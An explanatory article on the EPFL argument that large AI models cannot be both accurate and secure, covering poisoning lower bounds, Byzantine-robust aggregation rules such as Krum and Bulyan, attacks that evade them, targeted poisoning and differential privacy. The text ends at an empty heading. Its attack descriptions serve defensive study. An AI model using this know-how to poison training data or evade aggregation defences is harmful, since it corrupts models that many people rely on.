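# The EPFL argument that large AI models cannot be made safe, and the Tournesol project

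## What the EPFL researchers claim

Large AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots and the recommendation systems of video platforms, learn from what millions of people write, post and click. Some of this data is private, and some comes from operators who each run thousands of accounts. In 2022 and 2023, a group of computer scientists, most of them at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, argued that a highly accurate model trained on such data cannot also come with strong guarantees of privacy for the people who supplied it, or of resistance to people who supplied false data on purpose. They argued that better engineering cannot remove this limit. Some of the group also built Tournesol, a website that collects people's judgments of online videos under rules meant to stop any one participant from swaying the result much.

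### The paper and its authors

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues first made the argument in September 2022, in *SoK: On the Impossible Security of Very Large Foundation Models*, which reviewed what theorists had proved about learning from sensitive or untrustworthy data. "SoK" is short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security, and a "foundation model" is a large general-purpose model that others adapt to their own tasks. In May 2023 the group released a revision titled *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*. The researchers say Google's approval process had long delayed the paper because one of them had a second affiliation.

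Five of the authors were at EPFL: Sadegh Farhadkhani, Rachid Guerraoui, Nirupam Gupta, Rafael Pinot and John Stephan. El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi was at the École Polytechnique near Paris and Lê Nguyên Hoang at the Tournesol Association. The revision added Sébastien Rouault of Calicarpa, an information security and machine learning software company he co-founded in 2023, according to Swiss Cyber Storm's *Dr. Sébastien Rouault*. But El-Mhamdi and Rouault took their doctorates at EPFL, and Hoang was a postdoctoral researcher there, according to his biography at Télécom Paris, where he has taught since 2026.

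They share a background in distributed computing, the study of how multiple machines do one job together, and particularly in Byzantine faults. A machine with a Byzantine fault may do anything, such as send wrong numbers or coordinate with other faulty machines, whereas a machine that crashes only stops responding. The name comes from a puzzle about Byzantine generals, some of them traitors, who must agree on a plan of attack by messenger. A system tolerates Byzantine faults if it still works when up to *f* of its *n* participants behave this way and nobody knows which ones. Guerraoui had studied such behaviour for years before he turned to machine learning, according to EPFL's *machine learning in the face of adversity* (2018).

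Blanchard, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui et al. (2017) applied the idea to training models in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. They considered a server that collects a proposed update from each of many machines, and proved that the usual way of combining the updates fails if even one machine is Byzantine. Their replacement, Krum (named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire), scores each proposal by the sum of its squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps the proposal with the lowest score. Krum can withstand a little under half of the machines being Byzantine. However, the proof assumes that all honest machines draw their data from the same source, and the later paper's argument depends on what happens when they do not.

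### How one user can move an average

A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters. The number of parameters is its dimension, *d*. Training starts from more or less arbitrary values. For each piece of data, the computer calculates a gradient, a vector of *d* numbers indicating how to change each parameter to make the model fit that piece better. It averages many gradients, moves the parameters a small step in the resulting direction, and repeats this many times.

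Suppose a model has one parameter and three users, whose data imply changes of +2, +3 and +4. The average is +3. If the third user instead wants to poison the model and lower the parameter by 5, she can report −20, because the average of 2, 3 and −20 is −5. Blanchard and colleagues use the same arithmetic to prove that, for any weighted average in any number of dimensions, a user who knows the other reports can choose her own to produce any result she wants.

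The obvious fix is to take the middle value instead of the average. If two honest users report 2 and 3 and a poisoner reports −20, the middle value is 2, while the honest average is 2.5. One poisoner among three users can never push the middle value outside the range of the two honest reports, so the error here is at most 0.5. But the error can be large when honest users disagree widely. If they report 2 and 30, their average is 16, but the poisoner's −20 makes the middle value 2, an error of 14. The server cannot determine from the three reports whether −20 or 30 is the lie.

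This is why the heterogeneity of honest users, meaning how much their data and hence their gradients differ, matters so much. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026, with El-Mhamdi again a co-author) measures the robustness of a combining rule by its worst-case squared error divided by the variance of the honest vectors. A rule can therefore do well on this measure and still have a large error when the variance is large.

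In federated learning, phones compute gradients and send them to a server, so an attacker who controls a phone can send any vector. Most attackers don't have this access. To poison a chatbot, they have to publish web pages or posts and wait for the developer to collect them. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) argue that in some cases defences designed against arbitrary gradients are also the best possible ones against this kind of data poisoning, even though it appears to be a weaker attack.

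Averages can also leak private data. If the first two users in the example share their values (2 and 3), they can use the published average (3) to work out that the third user reported 4. The standard remedy is to add random noise, so that the result would look much the same with or without any one person's data, but this makes the average less accurate. Large models can leak data because they memorize particular training examples, and someone who asks the right question can extract some of them.

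### Four features of the data

El-Mhamdi and colleagues name four features that, in their view, make large AI models a much harder case than most of machine learning. The first is that the data come from users, because vetted text runs out. English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words, and 100 million books of 100,000 words each would contain 10^13. A billion people who each type 300 words a day would produce 10^15 words in a decade, a hundred times as much as all those books. (The authors also say this is a million times Wikipedia. Their own figures make it nearer 250,000 times, but the difference hardly matters.) The estimate covers everything people type, including private messages, so it indicates how tempting the data are, not how much any developer holds. The make-up of the training data for PaLM, a 2022 Google language model, is more telling. By the authors' figures, half was social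 media conversations, 27% web pages, 13% books and 4% Wikipedia. Many users are also fake. The authors say Facebook removed 6 billion fake accounts in 2019 alone.

The models are also enormous, and they memorize. The researchers give parameter counts that rise from 213 million in 2017 to 1.6 trillion in early 2021 and over 100 trillion late that year, though they use a round 10^12 for their own estimates. A model of that size can fit its training data exactly, and experiments had found that many models do best on new data when they do so. The researchers add that some theory suggests memorization "may be necessary" for good performance. They also argue, more speculatively and in the spirit of Alan Turing, that the brain has some 10^15 synapses, so if a conversation needs only 1% of them, a machine would need 10^13 parameters. (This treats a synapse and a parameter as roughly the same thing,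 which nobody has shown.) Size also helps a poisoner. This is easiest to see in linear regression, where each data point pushes the parameters along a single direction. If there are more parameters than data points, the honest data doesn't push the parameters at all in some directions, and a poisoner who finds one can push along it unopposed.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also argue that users disagree about what a model should produce, which they call fundamental heterogeneity. If three people complete "the greatest of all time tennis player is", one may write Roger Federer, another Novak Djokovic and the third Rafael Nadal. More data from each of them will not settle the disagreement. The researchers point out that one can often guess who wrote a text from its style alone, and that tasks such as image classification are different because people mostly give the same picture the same label.

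Even people with identical habits would look different in the data, because each supplies so little. Someone who types 300 words a day leaves about a million words in a decade, against a trillion parameters. If the gradients from a user's data vary with standard deviation σ in each of the *d* directions, the average over that user's $|D_n|$ examples typically misses the user's true mean by

$$\sigma\sqrt{d/|D_n|},$$

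which with these figures is a thousand σ. The formula supposes that the variation spreads evenly over all trillion directions, and real gradients need not oblige. Language is heavy-tailed on top of this: most phrases are rare, so a handful of odd ones can dominate a small sample. The revision of 2023 folds this last feature into heterogeneity and names three features in its conclusion.

The researchers extend their claim beyond text to recommendation systems and advertising. They reason that pictures on social media, likes, shares and viewing times also come from users, are high-dimensional, and vary from person to person.

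### The argument in steps

Put in order, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. High accuracy takes very large models and more data than vetted sources can supply, so developers turn to data from users.
2. These data differ greatly from person to person, contain private matters and include fabrications.
3. Training consists of averaging, again and again. With *N* users, the gradient of the total loss (the measure of how badly the model fits) is $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_n$, where $x_n$ is the vector that user *n*'s data contribute.
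4. A method that could secure every learning problem could therefore secure plain averaging, since averaging is itself a learning problem. If the model is a vector θ and each user's loss is $\lVert\theta - x_n\rVert^2$, the best model is exactly the average of the $x_n$.
5. Secure averaging has a minimum error in the worst case. One theorem gives a lower bound for any average that protects privacy, another for any average under poisoning, and both bounds grow as the users' vectors spread out, as they typically do in high dimension.
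6. So whoever wants the guarantees must pay in accuracy. In the words of the 2022 version, "security demands a drastic reduction of performance".

Steps 1 and 2 are observations about the AI industry and its data around 2022, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues hedge the first ("seems to require"). Steps 3 to 5 are mathematics. The move from step 4 to step 6 is doubtful, because a method that must work for *every* learning problem must handle the worst case of averaging, but a developer needs a method for only one problem. In a footnote to the first version, El-Mhamdi and colleagues concede that specific models may escape the result, for instance "if they do not learn anything", but add that there seems to be no clear reason why transformers, the design behind today's language models, would be a drastic exception. It is reasonable to put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that transformers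 are an exception, but the footnote does not prove that they aren't.

The researchers also acknowledge conditions under which their argument would not hold. If all users' data came from the same distribution, each user supplied enough of it and a majority were honest, learning could resist poisoning, as several papers had already proved, some of them by members of the group. The obstacle is heterogeneity in users' data, which the researchers call "the killer" in the 2022 text and "the bottleneck" in the revision. In both versions, they call the assumption of a common distribution dangerously unrealistic for large models and complain that most of the theory rests on it. The works they cite as examples include the conference version of the Krum paper, which El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui co-wrote.

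### What "impossible" and "safety" mean here

The authors state their conclusion in a weaker and a stronger form. In the abstract of the revision, they say it is impossible to build "arbitrarily accurate and secure" models. Read literally, this means only that accuracy and security cannot both rise without limit. It leaves open whether a model can be accurate enough to be useful and secure enough to trust. In the conclusion, they say that large AI models are "bound to be dangerous" and call for a moratorium on their large-scale deployment. This stronger claim needs further premises, chiefly that developers racing for performance will keep choosing accuracy over security, and that the resulting weaknesses are bad enough to do serious harm. The authors argue for both premises, but neither follows from a theorem about averages.

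Guerraoui has since been more hopeful. In EPFL's *Trustworthy AI without Trusted Data*, he and his team say that trustworthy AI can be built without trusting any single source of data. They offer ByzFL, a software library for testing and hardening federated learning against bad data. The two positions are compatible in theory, because a good combining rule limits the poisoners' influence even though, by the lower bounds, it cannot eliminate that influence while honest users disagree. Still, the two texts give very different impressions of how serious the problem is.

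In the 2023 title, "safety" replaced "security", but the paper uses the word more narrowly than is now common. Its theorems concern two guarantees: that the model reveals little about any one user, and that a given number of poisoners cannot change it much. They do not address models that pursue their own goals, the problem many people mean by "AI safety". The paper mentions alignment, the effort to make a system's objectives match human preferences, only as a possible fix (for example, teaching a model which messages are too sensitive to repeat), and the authors judge that no reliable alignment method exists.

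The researchers also raise concerns that their theorems do not cover. Parents discuss a child's illness by email, so deleting everything the child ever wrote would not protect the child's privacy. Real people who are honest in the technical sense of reporting their own data also write hate speech and spread rumours, and a model that averaged their data faithfully would pass these on. The first version of the paper concluded that the standard definition of privacy and the classical Byzantine model were both "flawed", which the revision changed to "not sufficient".

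## Theorems on poisoned averages

The argument about poisoning rests on one short theorem. A server has to compute the average of the honest users' vectors, but some of the vectors it receives are false and it cannot identify them. In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that every rule for combining the vectors will sometimes miss the honest average, by an amount that grows with how much honest users can disagree. They adapted the result from a 2021 paper on decentralized learning by several of them.

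### The proof

Suppose *N* users each report a vector, *f* of them (fewer than half) are poisoners, and no vector is longer than Δ, so that all of them lie in a ball of radius Δ around zero. Call the set of honest users *H* and the average of their vectors $\bar{x}_H$. The server knows *N*, *f* and Δ, but not who belongs to *H*. According to the theorem (number 2 in the paper), no rule can guarantee

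$$\lVert \text{estimate} - \bar{x}_H \rVert^2 \le \frac{f^2}{2(N-f)^2}\,\Delta^2$$

for all possible reports and all possible sets *H*.

To prove it, pick any direction *u*. Let *N* − *f* users report −Δ*u*, and let the remaining *f* report +Δ*u*. Perhaps the *f* users at +Δ*u* are the poisoners. Then the honest average is −Δ*u*. But perhaps the poisoners are *f* of the users at −Δ*u*. Then the honest group has *N* − 2*f* members at −Δ*u* and *f* members at +Δ*u*, and its average is

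$$-\Delta u + \frac{2f}{N-f}\,\Delta u .$$

The two averages are 2*f*Δ/(*N* − *f*) apart. The server sees the same reports either way and must give the same answer, and no point can be closer than half that distance to both averages. So in at least one of the cases the error is at least

$$\frac{f\Delta}{N-f}.$$

Squared, this is twice the amount in the theorem, and a footnote in the paper acknowledges that the factor of 2 is unnecessary.

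Suppose there are ten users, one of them a poisoner, with a single parameter and Δ = 1. Nine users report −1 and one reports +1. If the user reporting +1 is lying, the honest average is −1. If one of the nine is lying, the honest average is −7/9, or about −0.78. These averages differ by 2/9, so any answer is off by at least 1/9, about 0.11, in one of the two cases. The median, −1, is right in the first case and off by 0.22 in the second. The ordinary average, −0.8, is off by 0.2 in the first and 0.02 in the second. The midpoint, −8/9, has the smallest worst-case error because it is off by 0.11 in both.

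The *f* users at +Δ*u* are either liars or an honest minority with unusual views. The reports don't contain enough information to distinguish the two cases, so more computing power would not help. The server therefore risks excluding an honest minority if it discards these users' reports, or letting poisoners influence the result if it includes them.

The minimum error is Δ/9 if poisoners make up a tenth of users and Δ/2 if they make up a third, and it approaches Δ as their share approaches half. Fake accounts matter so much to the argument because each one raises *f*, and with it the minimum error.

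A very simple rule comes close to the minimum. Let the server shorten any vector longer than Δ to length Δ and then take the ordinary average of all *N*. That average equals

$$\bar{x}_H + \frac{f}{N}\left(\bar{x}_B - \bar{x}_H\right),$$

where $\bar{x}_B$ is the average of the poisoners' shortened vectors. Both averages lie in the ball, so they are at most 2Δ apart and the error is at most 2*f*Δ/*N*, which is less than twice the minimum. A lone poisoner can drag a plain average anywhere only because nothing limits the length of her vector. If the server knows nothing about honest users except that their vectors lie in the ball, no rule, however clever, can improve on this one by more than a factor of two.

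### One poisoner in a thousand

El-Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a model of 10^12 parameters and one poisoner per thousand users. They set Δ to the square root of *d*, which is 10^6, and conclude that the squared error cannot be made smaller than 10^6. The arithmetic is right if one uses the bound from the proof: 10^6/999 is about 1,001, and its square is about 1.002 million. (The theorem as stated gives half that.)

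A squared error of about a million is small for a sum over a trillion parameters. The error itself is 1,001, or 0.1% of the radius. Spread evenly, it would be 0.001 per parameter, while honest users typically differ from their average by about 1 on each parameter.

It can still do harm. Near the end of training the honest gradients largely cancel, so their average is short even though each one is long, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out in the 2022 version. Suppose a billion users' vectors scatter independently around zero, with standard deviation 1 in every direction. Their average then has a length of about √(10^12/10^9), or 32. A push of 1,001 from the poisoners would be about 30 times longer and would determine the direction of the model's next update.

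A more serious problem is that the example combines two different populations. The 2022 version derives Δ ≈ σ√*d* by assuming that users' vectors follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ in each of the *d* directions. Such vectors are long only because a trillion small deviations add up, and honest users differ by about σ along any single direction. The proof, however, puts all the disagreement along one direction, *u*. With the example's numbers, the honest group that includes the minority has a standard deviation of about 63,000 along *u*, but under the assumption used to derive Δ it would be 1.

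The theorem is still true, since it concerns the worst case for vectors of length up to 10^6. But the example does not show that poisoners could do this much damage to users who differ a little in every direction.

### What robust statistics can do

Statisticians have studied averages under attack since the 1960s, and they have a better measure for this situation, which is the largest variance in any single direction. The variance in a direction is the variance of how far each user's vector extends along it. For users who scatter evenly, the largest variance is σ², however many parameters there are, while the total variance, summed over all directions, is *d*σ².

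*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) surveys algorithms whose error depends on the largest variance and not on *d*. The adversary inspects all the samples and replaces a share ε of them with anything she likes. If the honest distribution has variance at most σ² in every direction, an efficient algorithm can estimate its mean with an error of order σ√ε, given enough samples. For a share of one in a thousand, this is about 0.03σ, up to a constant factor, compared with 1,001 in the example in the paper.

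Finding an efficient method took decades because the obvious ones fail in high dimension. An honest sample from a normal distribution is about σ√*d* from the mean, so a server can discard only points that are much farther out. If the adversary places her share at that distance, all in one direction, she moves the average by about ε√*d* σ, which is 1,000σ in the example. The coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value of each parameter separately, can be off by the same order, and so can the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the samples. The Tukey median, which takes every direction into account, avoids the problem, but computing it exactly is intractable in general. Two groups of computer scientists, which included Diakonikolas and Kane, found the first efficient methods.

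Their key observation is that the server doesn't need to find every false point. False points that scatter at random mostly cancel out. To move the average, they must form what Diakonikolas and Kane call a "conspiracy", with many of them pushing the same way, and a conspiracy leaves a trace. If a share ε of the points moves the average by δ, those points must lie about δ/ε away on average, which adds at least ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. A method called filtering makes use of this:

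1. Compute the variance of the reports in every direction and find the direction where it is largest.
2. If that variance is no larger than honest data would produce, return the average.
3. Otherwise, remove or down-weight the points that lie farthest out along that direction, and start again.

Filtering also throws out some honest points, but it can remove more false ones than honest ones at each step.

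The trace explains the σ√ε. With ε = 0.001 and σ = 1, a push of 1,001 would add about a billion to a variance that should be 1. A push of 0.03 adds about 1, which is small enough to be mistaken for variation in honest data.

The two theories give the same result, up to a constant factor, when they describe the same users. In the proof of Theorem 2, the honest minority makes the variance along *u* about 4 × 10^9. The statisticians' formula then gives √(0.001 × 4 × 10^9), or 2,000, compared with the theorem's 1,001. So the disagreement is about an empirical quantity, the variance of real users' gradients in the direction where they differ most. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that this variance must be large because people write so differently, but they derive √*d* from a normal distribution, which robust statistics handles very well.

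Even with unlimited data, no method, however robust, can get the error below order ε for a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction, or below order σ√ε if the variance is only known to be at most σ². This is because the adversary can make two distributions with different means produce exactly the same mixture of honest and false points. The proof of Theorem 2 uses the same idea.

### Fewer users than parameters

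The σ√ε guarantee requires somewhat more than *d*/ε samples. With a trillion parameters and one poisoner in a thousand, that means more than 10^15 users, each contributing one vector. A billion users would be about a million times too few, so a defender of the EPFL argument can fairly reply that the statisticians' theorem does not apply to models of this size.

But if the condition isn't met, the guarantee is weaker rather than lost. A large sample keeps the variance in the data close to the variance in the population. This fails when there are fewer users than parameters, because each user's vector points in a direction that hardly anyone else shares. Along that direction, this one user contributes *d*/*N* to the variance, which is 1,000 for a billion users. Poisoned data is harder to detect when the variance is 1,000 than when it is 1. The method of Diakonikolas and Kane still works with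 the larger figure, but the error rises from about 0.03 to about √(0.001 × 1,000), or 1, again up to a constant. That is about thirty times worse than before, but still a thousand times better than 1,001 and small next to the honest average, whose length is 32.

This calculation assumes that users scatter evenly, but real users form groups. Suppose one group writes in a language that few others in the data use. Their gradients will tend to point the same way, so the variance among honest gradients will be large in that direction, and poisoners can either hide within that variance or imitate the group. If the group is smaller than the share of poisoners that the server wants to withstand, filtering may remove it entirely. Heavy tails don't necessarily break the σ√ε guarantee, because it requires only bounded variance, not a normal distribution. But El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite evidence that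 the lengths of language gradients follow a power law, and some power laws have infinite variance.

Filtering at this scale is also impractical, and nobody trains a model this way. The server would need each user's gradient separately, and a billion gradients of a trillion numbers each come to 10^21 numbers for a single training step.

Another reply, which doesn't depend on the number of samples, is that all these guarantees limit the distance between the estimate and the honest average, but the attacker chooses the direction of the error. Someone who wants a chatbot to recommend one brand, or to misreport one fact, needs the model to change in only a few situations. A small error in the right direction might be enough, particularly if honest data has little effect on that direction and the attacker can repeat the error at every step.

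El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a theorem on such targeted attacks in their 2022 version. If the attacker knows which input she wants the model to get wrong, she needs only on the order of |*D*|/*d* false data points, whatever the defence. Here |*D*| is the size of the dataset and *d* is the VC dimension of the model, the largest number of examples that models of its kind can label in every possible way. They conclude that if *d* is far larger than |*D*|, a few false points, or even one, could suffice. By their own estimate of 10^15 words, though, the dataset has a thousand words for every parameter of a trillion-parameter model. If the parameter count is used as a stand-in for VC dimension, the attacker would need about a thousand false points, which is still very few among 10^15.

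For a developer worried about propaganda on particular topics, the theorem on targeted attacks is more relevant than the one on averages, because a model can have an average that is almost right and still be wrong about the one question the attacker cares about. However, the targeted theorem assumes the best possible attack, which a real attacker may not know how to find.

### Krum and the room it leaves

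The EPFL group's first defence was Krum, in 2017. A simpler rule would choose the vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but Blanchard and colleagues explain why this fails against two or more cooperating attackers. All but one of the attackers send distant vectors, which pull the average of all the vectors far from the honest ones. The last attacker sends that average, and the server picks it because it minimizes the total squared distance. Krum avoids this by counting only the distances to a vector's nearest neighbours. A false vector can then be chosen only if it is close to many others, some of which must be honest because there are too few attackers to have sent them all.

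The guarantee for Krum comes with a condition on the noise in the gradients:

$$\eta\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g\rVert .$$

Here *g* is the true gradient, σ is the standard deviation of an honest report in each direction, and η depends on the number of machines and how many are Byzantine. For ten machines with one attacker, η is about 4.8. With a trillion parameters, the true gradient would then have to be about 4.8 million times as long as σ. Machines can reduce σ by averaging over more examples before they report. If the gradient were a thousand times as long as the σ of a single example, each machine would need about 23 million examples per step. The true gradient shrinks near the end of training, so the condition eventually fails for any fixed number of examples. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) states the same condition in terms of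 the gradient's variance and length. Noise added to protect privacy increases that variance, which makes Krum's condition harder to meet.

Even when the condition holds, an attacker can shift the result of a rule based on distance a long way, as El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault described in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018). Two honest vectors typically lie about σ√(2*d*) apart, because they differ a little in every parameter. An attacker can match the honest average in every parameter except one and shift that one by almost σ√*d*, which is nearly a million σ for a trillion parameters. Her vector will still be closer to the honest vectors than they are to one another, so Krum will select it.

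Their remedy, Bulyan, first uses Krum to select a set of plausible vectors. Then, for each parameter, it averages the values near the middle, which removes the single wild value. But Bulyan tolerates attackers on at most a quarter of the machines, while Krum tolerates almost half.

An attacker can respond by shifting every parameter slightly instead, as *A Little Is Enough* (2019) describes. Suppose the attacker shifts each parameter of the honest average by half of σ. No single value looks unusual, so trimming the extremes does not remove it. The vector is also closer to the honest vectors than they are to each other, so Krum selects it. Yet its distance from the honest average is half of σ√*d*, or 500,000σ. The attack got past Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan.

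Filtering would catch this attack, at least when users scatter evenly, because all the attackers deviate in the same direction. If one user in a thousand is an attacker, the attackers add 0.001 × (500,000)², or 250 million, to the variance in that direction. This suggests that the weakness comes from rules that use only distances or single parameters, rather than from high dimension by itself.

Krum has another limitation, shared by every rule that returns one of the reports unchanged. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) considers an attacker who corrupts different parameters on different machines. Every report can then contain a bad value, even though most of the values for any given parameter are correct. A rule that picks one whole report would have no good one to pick, but taking the median of each parameter separately would still work.

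Krum also requires a lot of computation, since it compares every pair of reports. This is manageable for a few dozen machines in a data centre, but with a billion users and a trillion parameters, it would take about 10^30 operations per step.

### When honest users agree

The theorem's minimum error is small if honest users send nearly the same vector. If their vectors lie in a small ball around a common point, the theorem applies with the ball's radius as Δ, and the minimum error shrinks with Δ. If they all send exactly the same vector and are in the majority, the server returns that vector.

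As honest users with the same habits supply more data, their averages converge. With a million examples per user and a trillion parameters, those averages still lie about 1,000σ from the common mean, where σ is again the standard deviation from one example to the next. One poisoner in a thousand can then force an error of about σ. With a trillion examples per user, that error falls to about 0.001σ.

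El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite an algorithm that can bring the gradient of the honest users' loss arbitrarily close to zero if most users are honest, each user supplies enough data and messages arrive on time. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) assumes a simple version of this setting, in which all the data is drawn independently from one distribution and split evenly among the machines.

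A developer can create this situation by shuffling a dataset before dividing it among machines. This protects against faulty or hacked machines but not against poisoned web pages, because shuffling spreads the pages across all the machines and leaves no majority of clean reports. To use these defences against poisoners, the developer must keep each author's data together, which makes the reports differ as much as the authors do.

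Momentum gives some of the benefit of more data. Each machine sends a running average of its recent gradients instead of the latest one, so random noise partly cancels. With a weight of 0.99 on the past at every step, the running average reduces the standard deviation of independent noise to about a fourteenth. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022), from members of the EPFL group, combines this with a requirement on the combining rule called resilient averaging. The distance between the rule's output and the average of the honest reports must be at most a fixed multiple, λ, of the largest distance between any two honest reports. The paper also modifies Krum to withstand any minority of attackers. With ten machines, this raises the number of attackers it can tolerate from three to four.

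Momentum cannot remove real disagreements between users. A Federer fan and a Nadal fan will keep pulling the model in different directions, however long each averages their own gradients.

### Limits when honest users disagree

To handle users who disagree, the group measured a rule by the ratio of its worst-case squared error to the variance among honest users' reports. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) shows that if this ratio is at most κ, training with the rule reaches a point that is worse for honest users by at most an amount proportional to κ. The paper also proposes mixing each report with its nearest neighbours before combining all the reports, which makes existing rules more robust.

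No rule can have a coefficient κ below *f*/(*N* − 2*f*), a limit that Bareilles and colleagues state and that can be derived from the reports in the proof of Theorem 2. In the first case, the honest users agree perfectly, so their variance is zero and a robust rule must return their common value. In the second case, a minority of the honest users disagree, but the reports are the same, so the rule must return the same value. Dividing the squared error by the honest variance in this case gives *f*/(*N* − 2*f*). A robust rule must therefore return the value shared by any group of *N* − *f* users who agree exactly, even if the other users are honest.

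In February 2026, Bareilles and colleagues published new bounds for Krum and the first for MultiKrum, a variant that averages the reports with the *m* best scores. Engineers already preferred MultiKrum because it did better in experiments, but no one had proved that it was robust. With 100 machines and 10 attackers, their formulas give the following values for κ:

| Rule | κ is at least | κ is at most |
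|---|---|---|
| Any rule | 0.125 | – |
| Krum | 1.20 | 6.56 |
| MultiKrum, averaging 90 reports | 0.50 | 2.62 |

The best earlier upper bound for Krum was 6.75, so that improvement is slight. The lower bounds are more informative. Krum returns a single report, which is usually about as far from the average as users are from one another. Even with one attacker among 100 machines, Krum's κ is at least 0.98, whereas the lower bound for any rule is about 0.01. MultiKrum does better because it averages several reports, but with 10 attackers its κ is still at least four times the general lower bound. Whether the geometric median or the trimmed mean comes closer to that bound is an open problem.

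These formulas have no separate term for the number of parameters because the variance, which here is the total over all directions, already reflects it. In the example with a trillion parameters and one poisoner in a thousand, the total variance is 10^12 and κ is at least about 0.001, so no guarantee of this kind can limit the error to less than about 32,000. For the same users, the error of the plain average of shortened vectors is never more than 2,000. The guarantee is weaker because it must also hold when a few honest users account for nearly all of the variance. Researchers who want useful guarantees for very large models will probably need to measure variance by direction, as the statisticians do.

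Disagreement also lowers the number of attackers that a system can survive. In *Robust Distributed Learning: Tight Error Bounds and Breakdown Point Under Data Heterogeneity* (2023), Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues let the honest variance grow with the length of the honest average gradient *g*, up to *G*² + *B*²‖*g*‖² for some constants *G* and *B*. The squared error may then reach κ times this amount. If κ*B*² is 1 or more, the error can be as long as the gradient itself, even when the gradient is very long, and training may go nowhere. Putting in the smallest possible κ shows that the share of attackers must stay below

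$$\frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

This is the familiar one half when *B* is zero, a third when *B* is 1, and just under 1% when *B* is 10. So a platform whose users disagree strongly could be vulnerable to far fewer fake accounts than the usual talk of an honest majority suggests.

Some researchers outside this line of work claim more. *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (2023) presents a method meant to avoid errors that grow with *d* and to work with any number of Byzantine machines. A server that has only the reports can't handle a Byzantine majority, because the attackers can imitate honest users. Any method that does so needs other information, such as a small set of data that the server trusts. For a language model, that would be vetted text, and a small amount might help a lot if it were used only to check the rest.

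*On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote* (2025) analyses a method in which each machine reports only whether a parameter should go up or down, and the server follows the majority. An attacker therefore gains nothing by sending huge numbers. But the paper says that guarantees throughout the field still depend on dimension and on how much honest sources differ, and that signSGD "will at least suffer from the same limitations" in extremely large models.

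Guerraoui, Gupta and Pinot, who co-wrote the impossibility paper, have also written a textbook, *Robust Machine Learning: Distributed Methods for Safe AI*, on how to build distributed learning systems that provably keep working when a minority of machines misbehave. Despite its title, the book is consistent with the paper, because the lower bounds leave room for methods that limit harm without eliminating it. How much harm is acceptable depends on what the model is for. An error that barely affects a photo classifier could matter a great deal in a system that recommends news to two billion people.

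## Theorems on privacy and accuracy

A poisoner wants a large influence on a model, but someone who cares about privacy wants almost none, so that nobody can work out from the model what she wrote. A server can limit her influence by adding random noise, which makes the model less accurate. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use a second theorem about averages to argue that the loss of accuracy is prohibitive for large AI models.

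### Differential privacy

Suppose a health agency wants to know what share of people have diabetes. Each person's phone sends the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer with probability 1/4. A "yes" is three times as likely from someone with diabetes as from someone without, so a single answer proves little. But the agency can still estimate the share, *p*, because about 1/4 + *p*/2 of the answers will be "yes". With 10,000 people the estimate is typically off by about one percentage point, and with ten people by about 27 points.

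Differential privacy generalizes this idea. A randomized algorithm *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and for any set *S* of possible outputs,

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

In the survey, each phone's answer satisfies this with $e^{\varepsilon} = 3$, so ε is about 1.1, and δ is zero. The inequality has to hold for every pair of datasets, so it protects a person even from an attacker who knows everybody else's data. Suppose δ is zero and an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that someone's record is in the data. After seeing the output, he can be at most 52% sure that it is there if ε is 0.1, 73% if ε is 1 and 95% if ε is 3.

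The δ allows for rare failures. It must be far smaller than 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of people, because a server that picks one person at random and publishes her entire file satisfies the inequality with ε = 0 and δ = 1/*N*.

### One person or one sentence

A "record" can be everything one person contributed (user-level privacy) or a single training example, such as a sentence (example-level privacy). The inequality is the same, but user-level privacy is a much stronger guarantee. El-Mhamdi and colleagues complain that several well-known papers on private language models provide only example-level privacy, with ε of 3 or more.

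They give the example of someone who mentions the same private fact in five emails. If ε is 3, each email allows a factor of e³, or about 20, and all five together allow e¹⁵, or over 3 million. By the same reasoning, the failure probability δ can grow from one in a million to 17%. These numbers are only upper limits on what an attacker could learn, so they don't mean the secret has leaked, but the guarantee is now too weak for the writer to rely on.

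El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that better results on composition exist, though the guarantee still weakens quickly. Composition concerns how much privacy people lose in total when a server runs several private computations on the same data. The simplest rule adds up the epsilons. Under the advanced composition theorem, the total grows only with the square root of the number of computations, as long as each ε is small. For 10,000 training steps with an ε of 0.001 each, addition gives 10 and the advanced theorem gives about 0.7, with a tiny increase in δ. Training a model privately would be much harder without this theorem. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) uses it in one of its proofs.

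It doesn't improve the bound for the five emails, though. At an ε of 3, the usual formula gives a total above 280, which is worse than the 15 from simple addition. The formula also applies to repeated computations, whereas five emails in one dataset are five records, and the worst case for a group of five records is still 5ε.

A claim of differential privacy therefore means little unless it comes with ε, δ and the unit of protection. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite critics who say that companies choose unreasonably large values, such as an ε of 14 in Apple's iOS 10, and then keep collecting data, which adds to the privacy loss. An ε of 14 allows the protected data to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to 1.2 million in a single use.

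### The lower bound

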